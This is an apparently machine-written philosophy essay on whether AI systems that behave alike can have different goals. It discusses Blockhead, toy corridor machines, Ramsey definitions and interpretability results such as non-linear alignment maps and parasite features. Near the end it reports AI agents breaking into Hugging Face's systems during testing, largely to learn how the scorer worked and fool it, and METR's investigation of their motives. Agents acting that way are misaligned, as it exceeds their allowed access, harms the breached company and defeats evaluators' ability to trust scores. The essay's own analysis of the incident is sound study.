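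A very small theory of the pharmacist could go like this:

- Reading a prescription for a large dose tends to cause the belief that the dose would harm the patient.
- This belief and the desire to protect the patient together tend to cause the desire to stop the dose.
- The desire to stop the dose tends to cause a refusal.

To get the Ramsey sentence, we put variables in place of the belief (*b*), the desire to protect the patient (*d*) and the desire to stop the dose (*e*):

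∃b ∃d ∃e (reading a large dose tends to cause b, and b and d together tend to cause e, and e tends to cause a refusal)

Someone then wants to protect the patient if she has three states related in this way and is in the second of them, *d*. The definition specifies an input, an action and how a belief and two desires are related, without using mental words.

It is also far too easy to satisfy. Block illustrates this with a toy theory of pain, in which skin damage causes pain, pain causes worry and a cry of "Ouch", and worry causes a wrinkled brow. A machine with artificial skin, a brow, a recorded "ouch" and two states with the right causes and effects would fit this theory but feel nothing. Similarly, a model that only wants to match the pharmacist could fit the theory above. Its *b* would be a prediction that she will refuse, its *d* the goal of matching her, and its *e* the goal of refusing.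 The formula can't exclude this model because Lewis's method removes the names of mental states, and the words "harm" and "protect" occurred only in those names.

The remedy is a longer theory, with clauses describing how a desire combines with many different beliefs. A desire to protect patients, for example, tends to cause a desire to suggest half the dose when combined with the belief that half would be safe, and a desire to correct the pharmacist when combined with the belief that she has misjudged the dose. In the matching model, the latter belief would lead only to a new prediction of what she will say. The two systems could give the same answers throughout while having different states between input and output. How many such clauses a system must satisfy is a further problem, but this kind of definition at least lets us say that two systems with the same input-output profile want different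 things.

### Changing the corridor machines from inside

A state's causal role is what the state would bring about, so one way to find it is to change the state and observe the result. The three corridor machines give identical answers but react very differently to such changes.

Suppose an engineer fixes B's target at cell 1, so that B no longer copies the lamp's position into it. She then removes the rule that makes C give B's answer, so C pursues its own target, cell 5. She runs both machines on all 25 inputs again.

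| Machine's own cell | Usual answers, with the lamp in cells 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | B with its target fixed at 1 | Answers changed | C without the matching rule | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | stay, right, right, right, right | always stays | 4 | always right | 1 |
| 2 | left, stay, right, right, right | always left | 4 | always right | 2 |
| 3 | left, left, stay, right, right | always left | 3 | always right | 3 |
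| 4 | left, left, left, stay, right | always left | 2 | always right | 4 |
| 5 | left, left, left, left, stay | always left | 1 | always stays | 4 |
| Total | | | 14 | | 14 |

The totals are equal only because cells 1 and 5 are at opposite ends of the corridor. If the engineer had fixed B's target at cell 3, 10 answers would have changed. It matters more that one change to B makes all 25 answers correct for a machine heading to cell 1 than how many answers change.

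No single change does this to A. If the engineer changes the entry for (2, 4) from "right" to "left", A gives a wrong answer to that input and the usual answer to the other 24. She can send A to cell 1 only by rewriting 14 entries, and she would have to know the new answers beforehand. So the causal-role functionalist's claim that nothing in A functions as a target is testable. It means that A has 25 states that each produce one answer and no state that directs the answers as a group.

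The result for B is less clear than it looks, because with its target fixed at cell 1, B moves exactly like a machine that wants to reach the lamp but mistakenly believes the lamp is in cell 1. If a machine had one variable for where things are and another for which thing to approach, the engineer could change each separately and tell a false belief from a new desire. B has a single variable for both. Its lasting goal of reaching the lamp is therefore easier to find in the whole process of copying the lamp's position and stepping towards the copy than in the target's value at any moment.

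Identifying C's goal takes more than one intervention. With the matching rule in place, changing C's own target from 5 to 1 alters none of the 25 answers. Changing the target inside C's model of B to 1 alters the same 14 answers as making that change in B. An engineer who tried only the second intervention might conclude that C has B's goal. Removing the rule shows that C used its model of B only because of the rule, and that C's own target determines its answers without it.

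An input-output functionalist can object that each intervention creates a new machine with a new profile, and that the new machine's goal doesn't show what the old one's was. But the test on B was meant to find out what caused the original machine's steps. By fixing the target at cell 1, the engineer learned that the target had caused every step in the original B. The objection is stronger for C's own target, which caused no steps before she removed the rule.

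Causal-role functionalists could count C's target as a goal or deny that it is one. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's sample definition, pain causes wincing when no stronger desire conflicts with it, so a state can have a causal role even when other states prevent its effects. By that standard, C's target might be a goal that the matching rule always overrides. But Lewis wrote of "typical" causes and effects, and an effect that never occurs on any input is hardly typical. On either reading, a causal-role functionalist can still deny that C wants to reach the lamp.

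### Rich processing and borrowed moves

The interventions reveal a pattern in B that is missing from A. An input-output functionalist will ask why a mind needs such a pattern. Most existing answers are about intelligence and may not apply to goals.

Block answers that a lookup table's processing is not rich enough to count as intelligent. To the objection that he has simply redefined "intelligence", he replies with an example. Jones plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once, taking black in one game and white in the other. He copies each grandmaster's moves into the other game, a method he read about in a comic book. Anyone who learns this stops treating his play as a sign of genius. Block concludes that he has not changed the meaning of the word, because a performance that merely echoes someone else's does not show intelligence in the ordinary sense either.

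Jones's case has less to do with Blockhead than it seems to. If one of the grandmasters went home, Jones could not keep playing at their level, so his profile is nothing like a grandmaster's. He resembles a two-way radio, which Block distinguishes from Blockhead because the person at the other end of a radio has to hear the questions, whereas Blockhead's programmers finished their work before the conversation began. Block also says in a note that his machine is unintelligent because its processing is of the most elementary sort, not because it echoes someone's intelligence. It would be just as unintelligent if it had come together by a cosmic accident, with nobody's intelligence to echo.

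The argument then depends entirely on richness, which Block thinks may have something to do with applying abstract principles of problem solving and learning. He argues that this is enough to refute a definition, just as we can reject a definition of life that counts paper clips as alive without having a better one. This is a fair defence of his argument, but it doesn't help us determine whether a particular model has goals.

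A goal probably doesn't require rich processing, since B's processing is about as simple as A's and B still has something that functions as a target. The chess case is more useful for thinking about operative reasons. A grandmaster might move her bishop because the move threatens a rook, while Jones makes the same move in his other game because she made it. His reason for each move, like C's reason for each step, is somebody else's choice.

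### Efficiency and compression

Newell and Simon, two founders of artificial intelligence, proposed that the task of intelligence is to avoid an exponential explosion of search, in which each extra step multiplies the work. Pelczar compares a method that needs 2ⁱ steps for an input *i* digits long with one that needs *i*². At a trillion steps a second, the second method would take ten billionths of a second to process a 100-digit input, and the first would take about 40 billion years (Pelczar says 30 billion, but 2¹⁰⁰ trillionths of a second is nearer 40). Blockhead has a related problem, because its table grows exponentially with the length of the conversation, although the time it takes to find an entry does not.

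A defender of the Turing test could therefore define intelligence as the capacity to respond sensibly by a method that averts the explosion. Block, who credits the suggestion to Daniel Dennett, replies that this concedes his main point, because it makes intelligence depend partly on internal processing. He adds that if "averts" means postponing the explosion long enough for practical purposes, a variant of his machine might do that for a test of reasonable length. If it means avoiding the explosion altogether, humans may not count as intelligent, since our methods may only postpone it.

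Block adds that the condition wouldn't exclude every machine whose intelligence is doubtful. He imagines a computer that predicts what you would type by calculating the paths of all the particles in your body. It could continue for years by solving the same equations repeatedly, perhaps without a combinatorial explosion, and he thinks it arguably isn't intelligent either. Pelczar objects that the condition might exclude too much. Warm-blooded animals use far more energy to control their temperature than cold-blooded ones do, but they still control it. By the same reasoning, an inefficient brain might still think. He adds that no particular level of efficiency looks like the minimum for having a mind.

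These replies are convincing, and the corridor machines suggest that efficiency matters even less for goals. Only B has a target, yet A is at least as efficient in a corridor of five cells, because it finds its answer in one step while B has to copy a number and make a comparison.

The philosopher Jens Kipper has argued that a system is intelligent to the extent that it relies on data compression, and Blockhead doesn't compress anything. Pelczar treats compression as a special case of efficiency, because its only benefit is to save resources. It sends the same information with shorter signals, for example by giving the shortest codes to the most common messages. He concludes that if intelligence doesn't require efficiency, it doesn't require compression.

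His reply is a little quick, because compression can also mean replacing a long list of answers with a short rule that generates them. Such a rule can produce correct answers that nobody listed, which is a large part of what we value in intelligence. But Blockhead's list already contains every answer, so a rule would add nothing to its input-output profile. Insisting that Blockhead needs a rule anyway assumes that the profile isn't enough, which is the question at issue.

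A short rule doesn't guarantee a goal either. Someone could compress A's 25 entries to nine by storing one answer for each difference between the lamp's position and the machine's, from −4 to 4. Changing the entry for a difference of 2 would alter the answers for three inputs, (1, 3), (2, 4) and (3, 5). But no set of changes to the nine entries could send this machine to cell 1, because it would have to stay put on (1, 3) and step left on (2, 4), and these inputs share an entry. So the smaller table still has no target that an engineer could change.

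### Earlier states that produce later ones

In *Four Challenges to Functionalism*, Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson look to a mind's history for what an input-output account leaves out. They argue that believing the Earth is flat is not irrational in itself, but is irrational for someone with our past and our other beliefs. If a brain scientist used a probe to give you the thought that completed a famous proof, the thought would not be a sign of your intelligence, because intelligence requires later thoughts to come from earlier ones in the right way.

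Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson divide Blockhead's table into nodes, each of which lists possible inputs and an output for each one. Pelczar's spreadsheets are nodes of this kind. What happens to Blockhead affects which node comes next, but not what any node contains. Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson compare this to a recipe for roast duck that refers the cook to another recipe for the sauce. The first recipe determines which page the cook turns to, but has no effect on what is written there. A person's thoughts on Monday, by contrast, help to determine what she is like on Tuesday.

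Pelczar first answers that Blockhead's responses do depend on its past, since they depend on which sheet is open. The remaining difference is that all of Blockhead's possible ways of responding are written down beforehand. To show that this is irrelevant, he imagines a demon who, before Pelczar's birth, writes in a notebook every way in which his brain might ever respond. The notebook wouldn't deprive him of a mind. He then supposes that his brain states have no power to cause their successors, and that at each moment the demon consults the notebook and puts his brain into the right next state. Many early modern philosophers believed that God connects all events in roughly this way. Pelczar thinks he would still have exactly the beliefs and desires he has now, and that there would be no appreciable difference between his brain and Blockhead's.

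The demon case shows that writing the responses down in advance does not prevent a system from having mental states. But the demon's subject still differs greatly from Blockhead. At every moment, the subject has a complete human brain with many separate parts, and what the demon does next depends on their state. If the subject's desire for bread had been absent, the demon would have put his brain into a different next state. Blockhead's only internal state is the number of the open sheet. A causal-role functionalist can say that the demon preserves the pattern of dependence among mental states and merely adds an intermediate step to each link, whereas Blockhead lacks most of the links.

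Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson's condition also seems better suited to rationality and learning than to goals. It does bear on goals that last. Someone who finds the first bakery closed goes on to the next because she still wants bread, and her earlier desire helps explain her later one. But B has no memory and sets its target anew at every step. If B chooses its steps because of where they lead, then a system can do so without the kind of history Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson describe.

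### Beliefs that depend on one another

In an example of Pelczar's, someone believes that the rooster is crowing, and that if it is crowing then the Sun is about to rise. She then comes to believe that the Sun is about to rise. Pelczar says that she has inferred this only if her third belief depends on the first two. Otherwise she has just had three thoughts in a row. Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson write that part of what makes a state the belief that if P then Q is that it tends to cause the belief that Q when it occurs together with the belief that P. If Blockhead has no states that depend on one another in this way, it doesn't reason.

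Pelczar replies that an input-output functionalist can give the same account, with input-output states in place of deep brain states. One input-output state depends on two others, and Blockhead has the same input-output states as the person it replaced. Both sides need to exclude accidental dependence. If the first two beliefs caused a stroke, and the damage happened to leave her with the belief about the sunrise, she would not have inferred anything. Perhaps an inference requires that the third belief be highly probable given the other two. Pelczar points out that both kinds of functionalist can add this condition.

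Whether Blockhead meets the requirement depends on how we test for dependence. On Pelczar's view, Blockhead's belief about the rooster is a pattern in how it would respond, spread over many rows of the open sheet. An engineer could replace this sheet with the one for a person who is identical except that she doesn't believe the rooster is crowing. The table would then lead to sheets without the sunrise belief, so by this test the sunrise belief depends on the rooster belief. The engineer could instead keep the sheet and edit only the rows in which the body would say that the rooster is crowing. If the next input matches one of the other rows, the table will lead to the same sheet as before, and the body will still expect the sunrise. A person who lost the rooster belief before inferring the sunrise would normally not infer it.

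The high-probability condition doesn't capture this difference. In Blockhead the sunrise belief reliably follows the other two, because the programmers filled in the sheets to match a person in whom it does. A causal-role functionalist can say that the beliefs produced the conclusion in the person, while in Blockhead they only accompany the rows that lead to it. An input-output functionalist who identifies beliefs with states of the whole brain could adopt the causal-role account of inference. That might work for a robot with many interacting parts, but Blockhead's state at any moment is just the sheet it has open.

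This requirement has the closest connection to goals and reasons of all those proposed. In the Ramsey definition, the pharmacist's desire produces a refusal by combining with her belief about harm. Harm is her operative reason if that belief and that desire together produced the refusal. Blockhead's refusal comes from a single row of its table, and no other row contributes to it, not even those that express a belief about harm. B meets the requirement in a very simple form, because it stores its target separately from its record of its own position, and its step depends on both. B is not intelligent, so a causal-role functionalist who denies that a lookup table has goals is not just objecting that the table lacks intelligence.

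An input-output functionalist can insist that a reason requires only the coarser dependence found by swapping whole sheets, but still has to explain how B's reasons could differ from C's.

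## How closely the internal organisation must match

Causal-role functionalists hold that systems with the same internal organisation have the same goals. But two systems can have the same organisation when described broadly and not when described in detail. If the match must be exact, only near copies of us have goals like ours, but if a loose match is enough, almost anything might have them.

### Block's Martians

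Block raises this problem in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* before he describes his lookup machine. He imagines that we meet Martians who behave just as we do. We trade with them, write for their journals and enjoy their films. Psychologists from both planets then find that Martian minds work by very different mechanisms from ours, as if a designer had made a different choice at every stage. For example, a machine that draws inferences from English sentences could apply inference rules to them directly, or it could first translate them into an artificial language that displays their logical form. Translation adds a step but simplifies the rules.

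Block thinks it would be "crude human chauvinism" to decide that the Martians are not intelligent after all, but he also thinks that his lookup machine is unintelligent because of how it works. These judgements are consistent because he concludes only that at least one kind of processing rules out intelligence, however sensible the behaviour it produces. He doesn't claim that everything intelligent must use the same kind of processing. Similarly, a working hammer can't be made of butter, but it can be made of various other materials.

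A causal-role functionalist can take the same position about goals, but it helps her judge the pharmacist's model only if researchers find that the model is a lookup table. She could then deny that it shares the pharmacist's goal. If they find anything else, she needs to know how closely the internal organisation must match for the two to share a goal.

### Three grains of match

How closely the internal organisation of two systems must match depends on which theory supplies the causal roles. In *What Is Functionalism*, Block distinguishes conceptual functionalism, which takes the roles from everyday psychology, from psychofunctionalism, which takes them from scientific psychology. The philosopher William Lycan suggested adding much of human physiology to the theory. These proposals suggest three levels of detail at which two systems might match.

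Two variations on machine B illustrate the difference. B compares its target with its position. Another machine could instead subtract its position from its target, then step right if the result is positive, step left if it is negative and stay still if it is zero. An engineer could also build two copies of B, one from electrical relays and one from transistors.

| Grain | What must correspond | B and the subtracting machine | B in relays and B in transistors |
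|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday roles | States that do what we ordinarily say beliefs and desires do | Match | Match |
| Algorithm | The intermediate steps and their order | Differ | Match |
| Full wiring | Every component and connection | Differ | Differ |

If the full wiring had to match yours, Martians would have no beliefs or desires, and strictly, neither would any other human, since no two human brains have the same connections. Requiring the same algorithm would also exclude Martians, because their psychological mechanisms differ from ours. A functionalist could avoid this chauvinism by saying that a close match is sufficient for having the same goals but not necessary. That claim is safe, but we can't use it to judge systems that don't match closely, which include every trained network.

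Even everyday roles can be too fine-grained. Block and Jerry Fodor pointed out that one person might say "damn" on stubbing a toe where another says "darn". If a theory includes this difference in the role of pain, the two people's pains are different states. So are their desires to avoid pain, the beliefs that combine with those desires, and so on, until the two people share almost no mental states. Similarly, two pharmacists who word their refusals differently would have different goals. Input-output functionalists face a similar problem, since the pharmacists also have different input-output profiles, so both kinds of functionalist have to say which differences to ignore.

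Ignoring too many internal differences leads to the opposite fault, which Block calls liberalism. He imagines a vast army of people who control a robot body, each doing the job of one box in a table that describes a human mind. The army's organisation matches the table, but many people doubt that the army feels pain or sees red. Lycan's proposal to include physiology would exclude the army, but Block objects that it would also exclude the Martians.

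The army is a more troubling case for feelings than for goals. We ordinarily say that two chess players both want to win even if one calculates every line and the other relies on remembered patterns. Differences of algorithm don't normally count as differences in what someone wants, which suggests that everyday roles describe goals at the right level of detail. But everyday roles are easy to fill, and Block gives the example of a device that seems to fill them by describing somebody else's mind.

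### A robot that works from a theory of you

The device is a robot that looks like you and has a computer for a brain. The computer stores a complete theory of your psychology and a description of your current mental states. When something happens to the robot, a sensor produces a description of the event. The computer deduces what you would think and do, then sends a description of the action to a mechanism that makes the body perform it.

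Block thinks that this robot arguably has no thoughts and merely simulates yours, though he admits that his argument is incomplete. He asks us to replace the computer with a tiny person who reads only Chinese and has a Chinese manual describing your psychology. Someone asks the robot who its favourite philosopher is. The tiny person receives a description of the sound, works out that you would make the noise "Heraclitus", and makes the robot produce it, without understanding the question or the answer.

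The tiny person's ignorance doesn't establish this, because a part can lack what the whole has. Lycan made a similar objection to Block's army. If you shrank to the size of a molecule and stood inside someone's brain, you would see only molecules bouncing about, and it might seem absurd that they could amount to an experience. Block accepts that such intuitions are easy to manipulate. In a footnote he says that some systems with people inside them are intelligent, but that this robot isn't, because the causal relations among its states do not mirror those among ours.

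Whether they do depends on how the computer makes its deductions. Suppose it has an entry for your desire for bread and another for your belief that the bakery is open. Together these cause it to write an entry for your intention to go there, which makes the robot walk to the bakery. If an engineer deletes the entry for the desire, the robot stays at home. These entries have the causes and effects that everyday psychology gives to a desire, a belief and an intention. The computer has to read one entry before it writes the next, but this only adds a step to each causal link, as the demon does when he puts Pelczar's brain into its next state. A different program might derive your movements from the theory without producing an entry for the intention. It would give the same outputs but have fewer of the right internal relations.

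Arguably, the robot only represents your goals, because its entries are premises about you. A rival who wanted to keep you from the bakery could use the same entries to predict your route and block it. The entry for your desire would then help the rival frustrate that desire, so having the entry isn't enough to make the rival want bread. Unlike the rival, the robot also has an instruction to do whatever you would do. Someone who thinks the robot has no goals of its own will say that it goes to the bakery because of this instruction, whereas you go because you want bread.

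But as long as the instruction is in place, the entry for your desire makes the robot seek bread. A functionalist who matches only everyday roles should therefore accept that a robot running the entry-by-entry program wants bread. To deny this, she would have to add that a desire must produce action without such an instruction. Block's lookup machine combines very simple processing with an enormous memory, but this robot doesn't, so Block doubts that unintelligent devices that behave intelligently have any interesting kind of processing in common.

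### Machine C and a model of the pharmacist

Machine C, with its rule to give B's answer, is a very small version of this robot. Its model of B contains a state that is set by the lamp's position and, together with the machine's own position, determines every step. A Ramsey definition requires only that a system have states with the right relations, and C has such states even though it also has other parts. If machines this simple have goals, C has the goal of reaching the lamp at the everyday grain of description. To say that only B has this goal, a causal-role functionalist must use a finer description that includes C's matching rule.

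Everyday psychology suggests a compromise, because people can want one thing for the sake of another. A lawyer wants her client to win, but she would have argued for the other side if it had hired her first. C might likewise pursue the lamp for the sake of matching B. C would then have B's goal but take its steps for a different reason.

The case for attributing the pharmacist's goal to a network trained to imitate her might be stronger than the case for attributing B's goal to C. Imitation training does not explicitly program in a rule to give her answers. The trained network could contain states related to one another in the same way as her beliefs and desires, and connected directly to its outputs, with no separate rule and no other target. Nothing in such a network would mark these states as a description of somebody else, so calling them "only a model of her" might mean no more than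 that she had them first.

The case against is stronger if the network can imitate many people. A language model trained on the records of several pharmacists could continue a careless one's notes as readily as a careful one's. Evidence about who is writing would turn its state for "protect the patient" on or off. The careful pharmacist's desire doesn't depend on evidence about which pharmacist she is, so the two states have different causes, and causes are part of a causal role. An ordinary model's outputs could reveal this difference. But a perfect imitation of one pharmacist would respond as she would to any suggestion that she had stopped caring, so only intervening on its internal states could reveal the difference.

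### The triviality objection

The argument so far has assumed that we can tell which states of a system correspond to which roles. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) discusses the objection, made famous by Hilary Putnam and John Searle, that almost any physical system implements almost any organisation if we may choose the correspondence freely.

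The device that says whether it has received an odd or an even number of 1s makes a convenient example. With 0 as a second possible input, its table is:

| Current state | Input 0 | Input 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Even | Says "Even" and stays in Even | Says "Odd" and goes to Odd |
| Odd | Says "Odd" and stays in Odd | Says "Even" and goes to Even |

If the machine starts in Even and receives 1, 0, 1, it passes through Even, Odd, Odd, Even. Block shows how a bucket of water could match this sequence. Suppose the water warms from 10 to 13 degrees while somebody shouts the same inputs at it. If we count 10 and 13 degrees as Even and 11 and 12 as Odd, the water passes through the right states in the right order. We can map the heat it gives off to the outputs in a similar way.

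Block and David Chalmers both answer that the system must do what the table requires for the inputs it might have received, as well as for the actual sequence. If the second input had been 1, the device would have returned to Even, but the water would still have been at 12 degrees, which counts as Odd. The correspondence holds for only one of the eight possible sequences of three inputs.

This reply excludes the bucket but not everything it should. A tape that simply records its inputs would meet all the table's requirements for changes of state, if we count a tape with an even number of 1s as Even and any other as Odd. Blockhead also records its inputs, because its place in the tree depends on everything the interrogator has typed. Suppose that Aunt Bertha's state at each moment depends only on how she began and what she has read since. We could then pair each place in the tree with the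 state she would be in. Blockhead would pass through the right states and give the right replies in every possible conversation, so a causal-role functionalist would have to say that it has Bertha's mind.

Chalmers blocks this with a further requirement. As Geiger and colleagues explain, he describes a system's total state as a combination of components. Each component must correspond to a part of the physical system, and the parts must affect one another as the components do. Bertha's belief that it is raining and her desire to stay dry would have to correspond to different parts of Blockhead, but Blockhead's only state is its position in the tree.

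Machine A shows what this requirement achieves. Suppose A turns each of its 25 inputs into an arbitrary code number and looks up the answer beside that number. We could pair each code with the lamp's position in the corresponding input and call that position A's target. To change the target from 4 to 1 when A is in cell 2, an engineer would replace the code for (2, 4) with the code for (2, 1), and A would step left, as B would. This works for every input and every new target. But A's target is not a separate part, so the engineer has to know A's position to choose the new code. B's target is stored separately, so she can write 1 into it without knowing anything else.

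The claim that nothing in A functions as a target therefore depends on how A finds its entries. If A used a row number for its own position and a column number for the lamp's, an engineer could fix the column at 1 and send A to cell 1 from anywhere in the corridor. A would then differ from B only because it consults a table, while B makes a comparison. A causal-role functionalist who thought that B had a goal would have little reason to deny that A had one.

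### Free mappings in neural networks

Researchers who study trained networks have to choose correspondences too, because a variable in an algorithm rarely matches a single neuron. They use an alignment map, a reversible function that turns a layer's activations into numbers, some of which are supposed to be the algorithm's variables. To test whether a network follows B's algorithm, for example, they could run it on (2, 4) and on (5, 1). They would replace the supposed target in the first run with the one from the second, translate the result back into activations and see whether the network now steps left. The interchange intervention accuracy is the proportion of such swaps that give the answer the algorithm predicts.

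Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that this test is trivial if the map can be any reversible function. Their theorem has five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
- In every layer, some pattern of activations would produce each possible output.
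- The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network gives the correct answer to every input.

Under these assumptions, every algorithm that solves the task passes the test on the network, as long as the swapped-in values come from possible inputs. Roughly, this is because each layer still contains all the information in the input, so a complicated enough map can extract any variable from it. Every output also has activations that produce it, so the map can turn a changed variable into whatever answer the algorithm requires.

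This result is a serious problem for causal-role functionalism, because if two networks meet the assumptions and give the same answers, both implement every algorithm that gives those answers. Learning that one of these networks implements an algorithm would then tell us nothing beyond its input-output profile, and the two functionalisms would no longer differ for these networks. To keep them distinct, a causal-role functionalist has to restrict the map.

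The experiments show how much accuracy can depend on the flexibility of the map. In one, a small network received two pairs of items and had to judge whether the items were equal in both pairs or in neither. With linear maps, which can only rotate or reflect the space of activations, accuracy for two candidate algorithms fell sharply in the third layer. With non-linear maps, it was nearly perfect in every layer. Accuracy was above 80 per cent even for untrained networks with random parameters. A third algorithm stayed at about 50 per cent with every kind of map, apparently because the non-linear map was too small.

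Sutter and colleagues also tested Pythia language models with between 31 million and 410 million parameters. The models had to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" with the other person's name. Only the two largest models learned to do this, but the researchers aligned the algorithm with models of every size, and the alignment was perfect for untrained models. The theorem doesn't cover the untrained models, because it applies only to networks that solve the task. An untrained network isn't following an algorithm for completing the sentence, so the map must have supplied the algorithm.

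The maps worked on new examples with names seen in training but failed on examples with unseen names. Geiger and colleagues base their answer on this kind of failure. They accept that a network implements an algorithm if any map, however strange, makes the two correspond. But they argue that an implementation explains behaviour well only if it helps predict what the system will do with new inputs or after further training. They also say that the non-linear maps were too hard to learn, though in the main experiments this was true of only one algorithm.

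Their answer is persuasive about explanation, but the question of whether a model wants to protect patients is about the model, not about which description is most useful. A causal-role functionalist could reply that a map that generalises is evidence of parts that the network itself uses, as B uses its target. On this view, successful prediction is evidence that the organisation is right, but it isn't what makes it right.

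Another response is to allow only simple maps. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) defines its representations with linear maps that cannot magnify the activations. But *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that linear maps can also find variables a network doesn't use. Its hypothetical example is a language model that correctly chooses "is" or "are" by whether the subject is singular or plural, with an added neuron that records the subject's gender as −1 for masculine and 1 for feminine. The neuron has no outgoing connections, so it can't affect the output.

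Suppose that the model chooses the verb by a number *n*, which is −0.5 for singular subjects and 0.5 for plural ones, and call the gender neuron *g*. A linear map can replace these numbers with *g* + *n* and *n* − *g*. For "the man" they are −1.5 and 0.5, and for "the woman" the sum *g* + *n* is 0.5. If a researcher puts the woman's sum into the man's sentence and translates back, the new value of *n* is

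(0.5 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.5

and the model says "are". Gender seems to control the verb, although the model never uses it for that. Sutter and colleagues report finding such parasite features in trained models, in tests of grammatical agreement and of two-digit addition. They conclude that behaving as an algorithm predicts under intervention is necessary for a faithful interpretation but not sufficient.

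A researcher looking for a goal of protecting patients in the model could make the same mistake. One direction in the model's activations might separate harmful doses from safe ones, while an unrelated direction makes the model refuse. A map that mixed the two directions could produce a variable through which harm seems to cause refusal, even if the model refuses only because it predicts that the pharmacist would.

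## Whether systems that behave alike can have different goals

If systems that behave alike always had the same goals, researchers could infer a model's goals from its outputs without looking inside it. Block needed his lookup machine to cast doubt on the link between behaviour and intelligence, but he thinks older objections had already refuted such a link for belief, desire and pain.

### Why the older objections work better for desires

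Chisholm and Geach pointed out that a desire's effects depend on the rest of the mind. Different combinations of mental states can therefore produce the same behaviour. In Block's example, someone might groan because they are in pain and have ordinary preferences, or because they are not in pain but have an overwhelming desire to seem so. Similarly, the pharmacist refuses to give a patient a large dose because she wants to protect him and believes the dose would harm him. A malicious colleague who believed the dose would cure him would also refuse.

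Putnam imagined a community of "super-super-spartans", who feel pain but have no disposition to show it. If such people are possible, no behavioural disposition is necessary for pain. Block adds the reverse case of people who pretend perfectly to be in pain, which suggests that no behavioural disposition is sufficient either. Goals can be faked too, since someone may pretend to have one goal because she has another. For example, a spy who wants to ruin a hospital could work there for years as a careful pharmacist.

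These stories are less damaging to input-output functionalism than to behaviourism. The spy would drop the pretence if her employers ordered it, so her input-output profile differs from an honest pharmacist's. To match that profile, she would have to be a perfect actor who kept up the pretence whatever happened. Because pain has a feeling of its own, we can believe that the super-super-spartans are in pain. It is much less clear that someone still wants to ruin a hospital if nothing could ever lead her to harm it, plan to harm it or admit to the wish.

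However, Chisholm and Geach's point can also apply to a whole profile. Imagine two models, D and E, whose only outputs are "approve" and "refuse". Each multiplies the odds that a dose will harm the patient by how bad the harm would be compared with going without the drug, and refuses if the result is above 1. For a certain dose, their calculations are:

- **D:** odds of 1 to 10, harm 20 times as bad: (1/10) × 20 = 2
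- **E:** odds of 1 to 5, harm 10 times as bad: (1/5) × 10 = 2

Both models refuse. Suppose E always starts with odds twice as high as D's. By the standard rule for updating on evidence, a new blood test multiplies both models' odds by the same factor, so their results stay equal. D and E therefore give the same answer about every dose after any evidence, although D gives twice as much weight to harm. An engineer could tell them apart by setting both models' odds to 1 to 15. D would get 20/15, which is above 1, and refuse, while E would get 10/15 and approve.

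Machine C's target of cell 5 makes no difference to its steps, but D and E use their weights in every decision. A causal-role functionalist can say that D cares more about harm than E. An input-output functionalist has to say that only the product of odds and weight is real, and that there is no further fact about how much either model cares. That is easy to accept about two small programs but harder about two people. People can also say how likely they think harm is, which would normally reveal the difference. However, a model with D's weights could have learned to report E's odds.

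### Two reasons for one act

Donald Davidson made a related point about reasons in *Actions, Reasons, and Causes* (1963). A person can have a reason to do something but do it for a different reason. Suppose the pharmacist knows that a dose would harm the patient and also that the drug is running out. Either fact would justify refusing, but she might refuse only because of the harm. Davidson argued that the reason she acted on is the one that caused her to refuse.

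Someone acts on a reason only if it causes the action in the right way. If her worry about the patient makes her hand shake so that she hits the "refuse" key by accident, the worry causes the refusal but isn't her reason for it. Davidson later admitted that he could not spell out what the right way is. Still, most philosophers accept that the reason has to make some causal contribution.

An input-output functionalist can often use the pharmacist's profile to draw Davidson's distinction, by asking whether she would have approved a safe dose when the drug was running out. This test fails when either consideration alone would have been enough for a refusal. For example, one program might check for harm first, refuse at once if it finds any, and otherwise check the stock. Another program might make the same checks in the opposite order.

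| Would the dose do harm? | Is the drug running out? | Answer of both programs | What produces it if harm comes first | What produces it if stock comes first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Refuse | Harm | Shortage |
| Yes | No | Refuse | Harm | Harm |
| No | Yes | Refuse | Shortage | Shortage |
| No | No | Approve | Neither | Neither |

The programs have the same input-output profile, but when a dose is harmful and the drug is scarce, one refuses because of the harm and the other because of the shortage. The harm-first program never checks the stock in that case. An input-output functionalist can't distinguish the programs by treating each check as a small system with its own profile, as Pelczar does with the brain inside Nestor, because both programs contain both checks. They differ only in which check's result reaches the output, which is a fact about causal roles.

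In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on computer-security tasks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Investigators had to choose between two motives that could explain the break-in. The agents might have been looking for the answers to their tasks, or for information about the automated scorer so that they could fool it. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the incident with a researcher from Redwood Research. Its report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), concluded that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer".

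The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, which included the reasoning the agents wrote out before acting, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another. Redwood researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2026), summarizing the findings, reports that the agents' most common reason for joining the attack was to learn how the scorer worked so that they could trick it. Others wanted solutions to particular tasks, or access to shared infrastructure. METR notes that many agents were already confident that their tasks were impossible, so they were probably not looking for legitimate solutions. Here the investigators applied Chisholm and Geach's point in reverse, using what the agents believed to work out what they wanted.

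Both kinds of functionalist can use this evidence. An input-output functionalist can count written reasoning as output because the model produces it, and a causal-role functionalist can treat it as an intermediate state because it affects what the model does next. But an agent may not act for the reason it writes down. METR also had to leave much of the reading to other AI agents, which made mistakes and tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were studying. The conclusion is a reasonable judgement about the group's main motive, but it doesn't establish what motivated each agent.

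### Inferring rewards from behaviour

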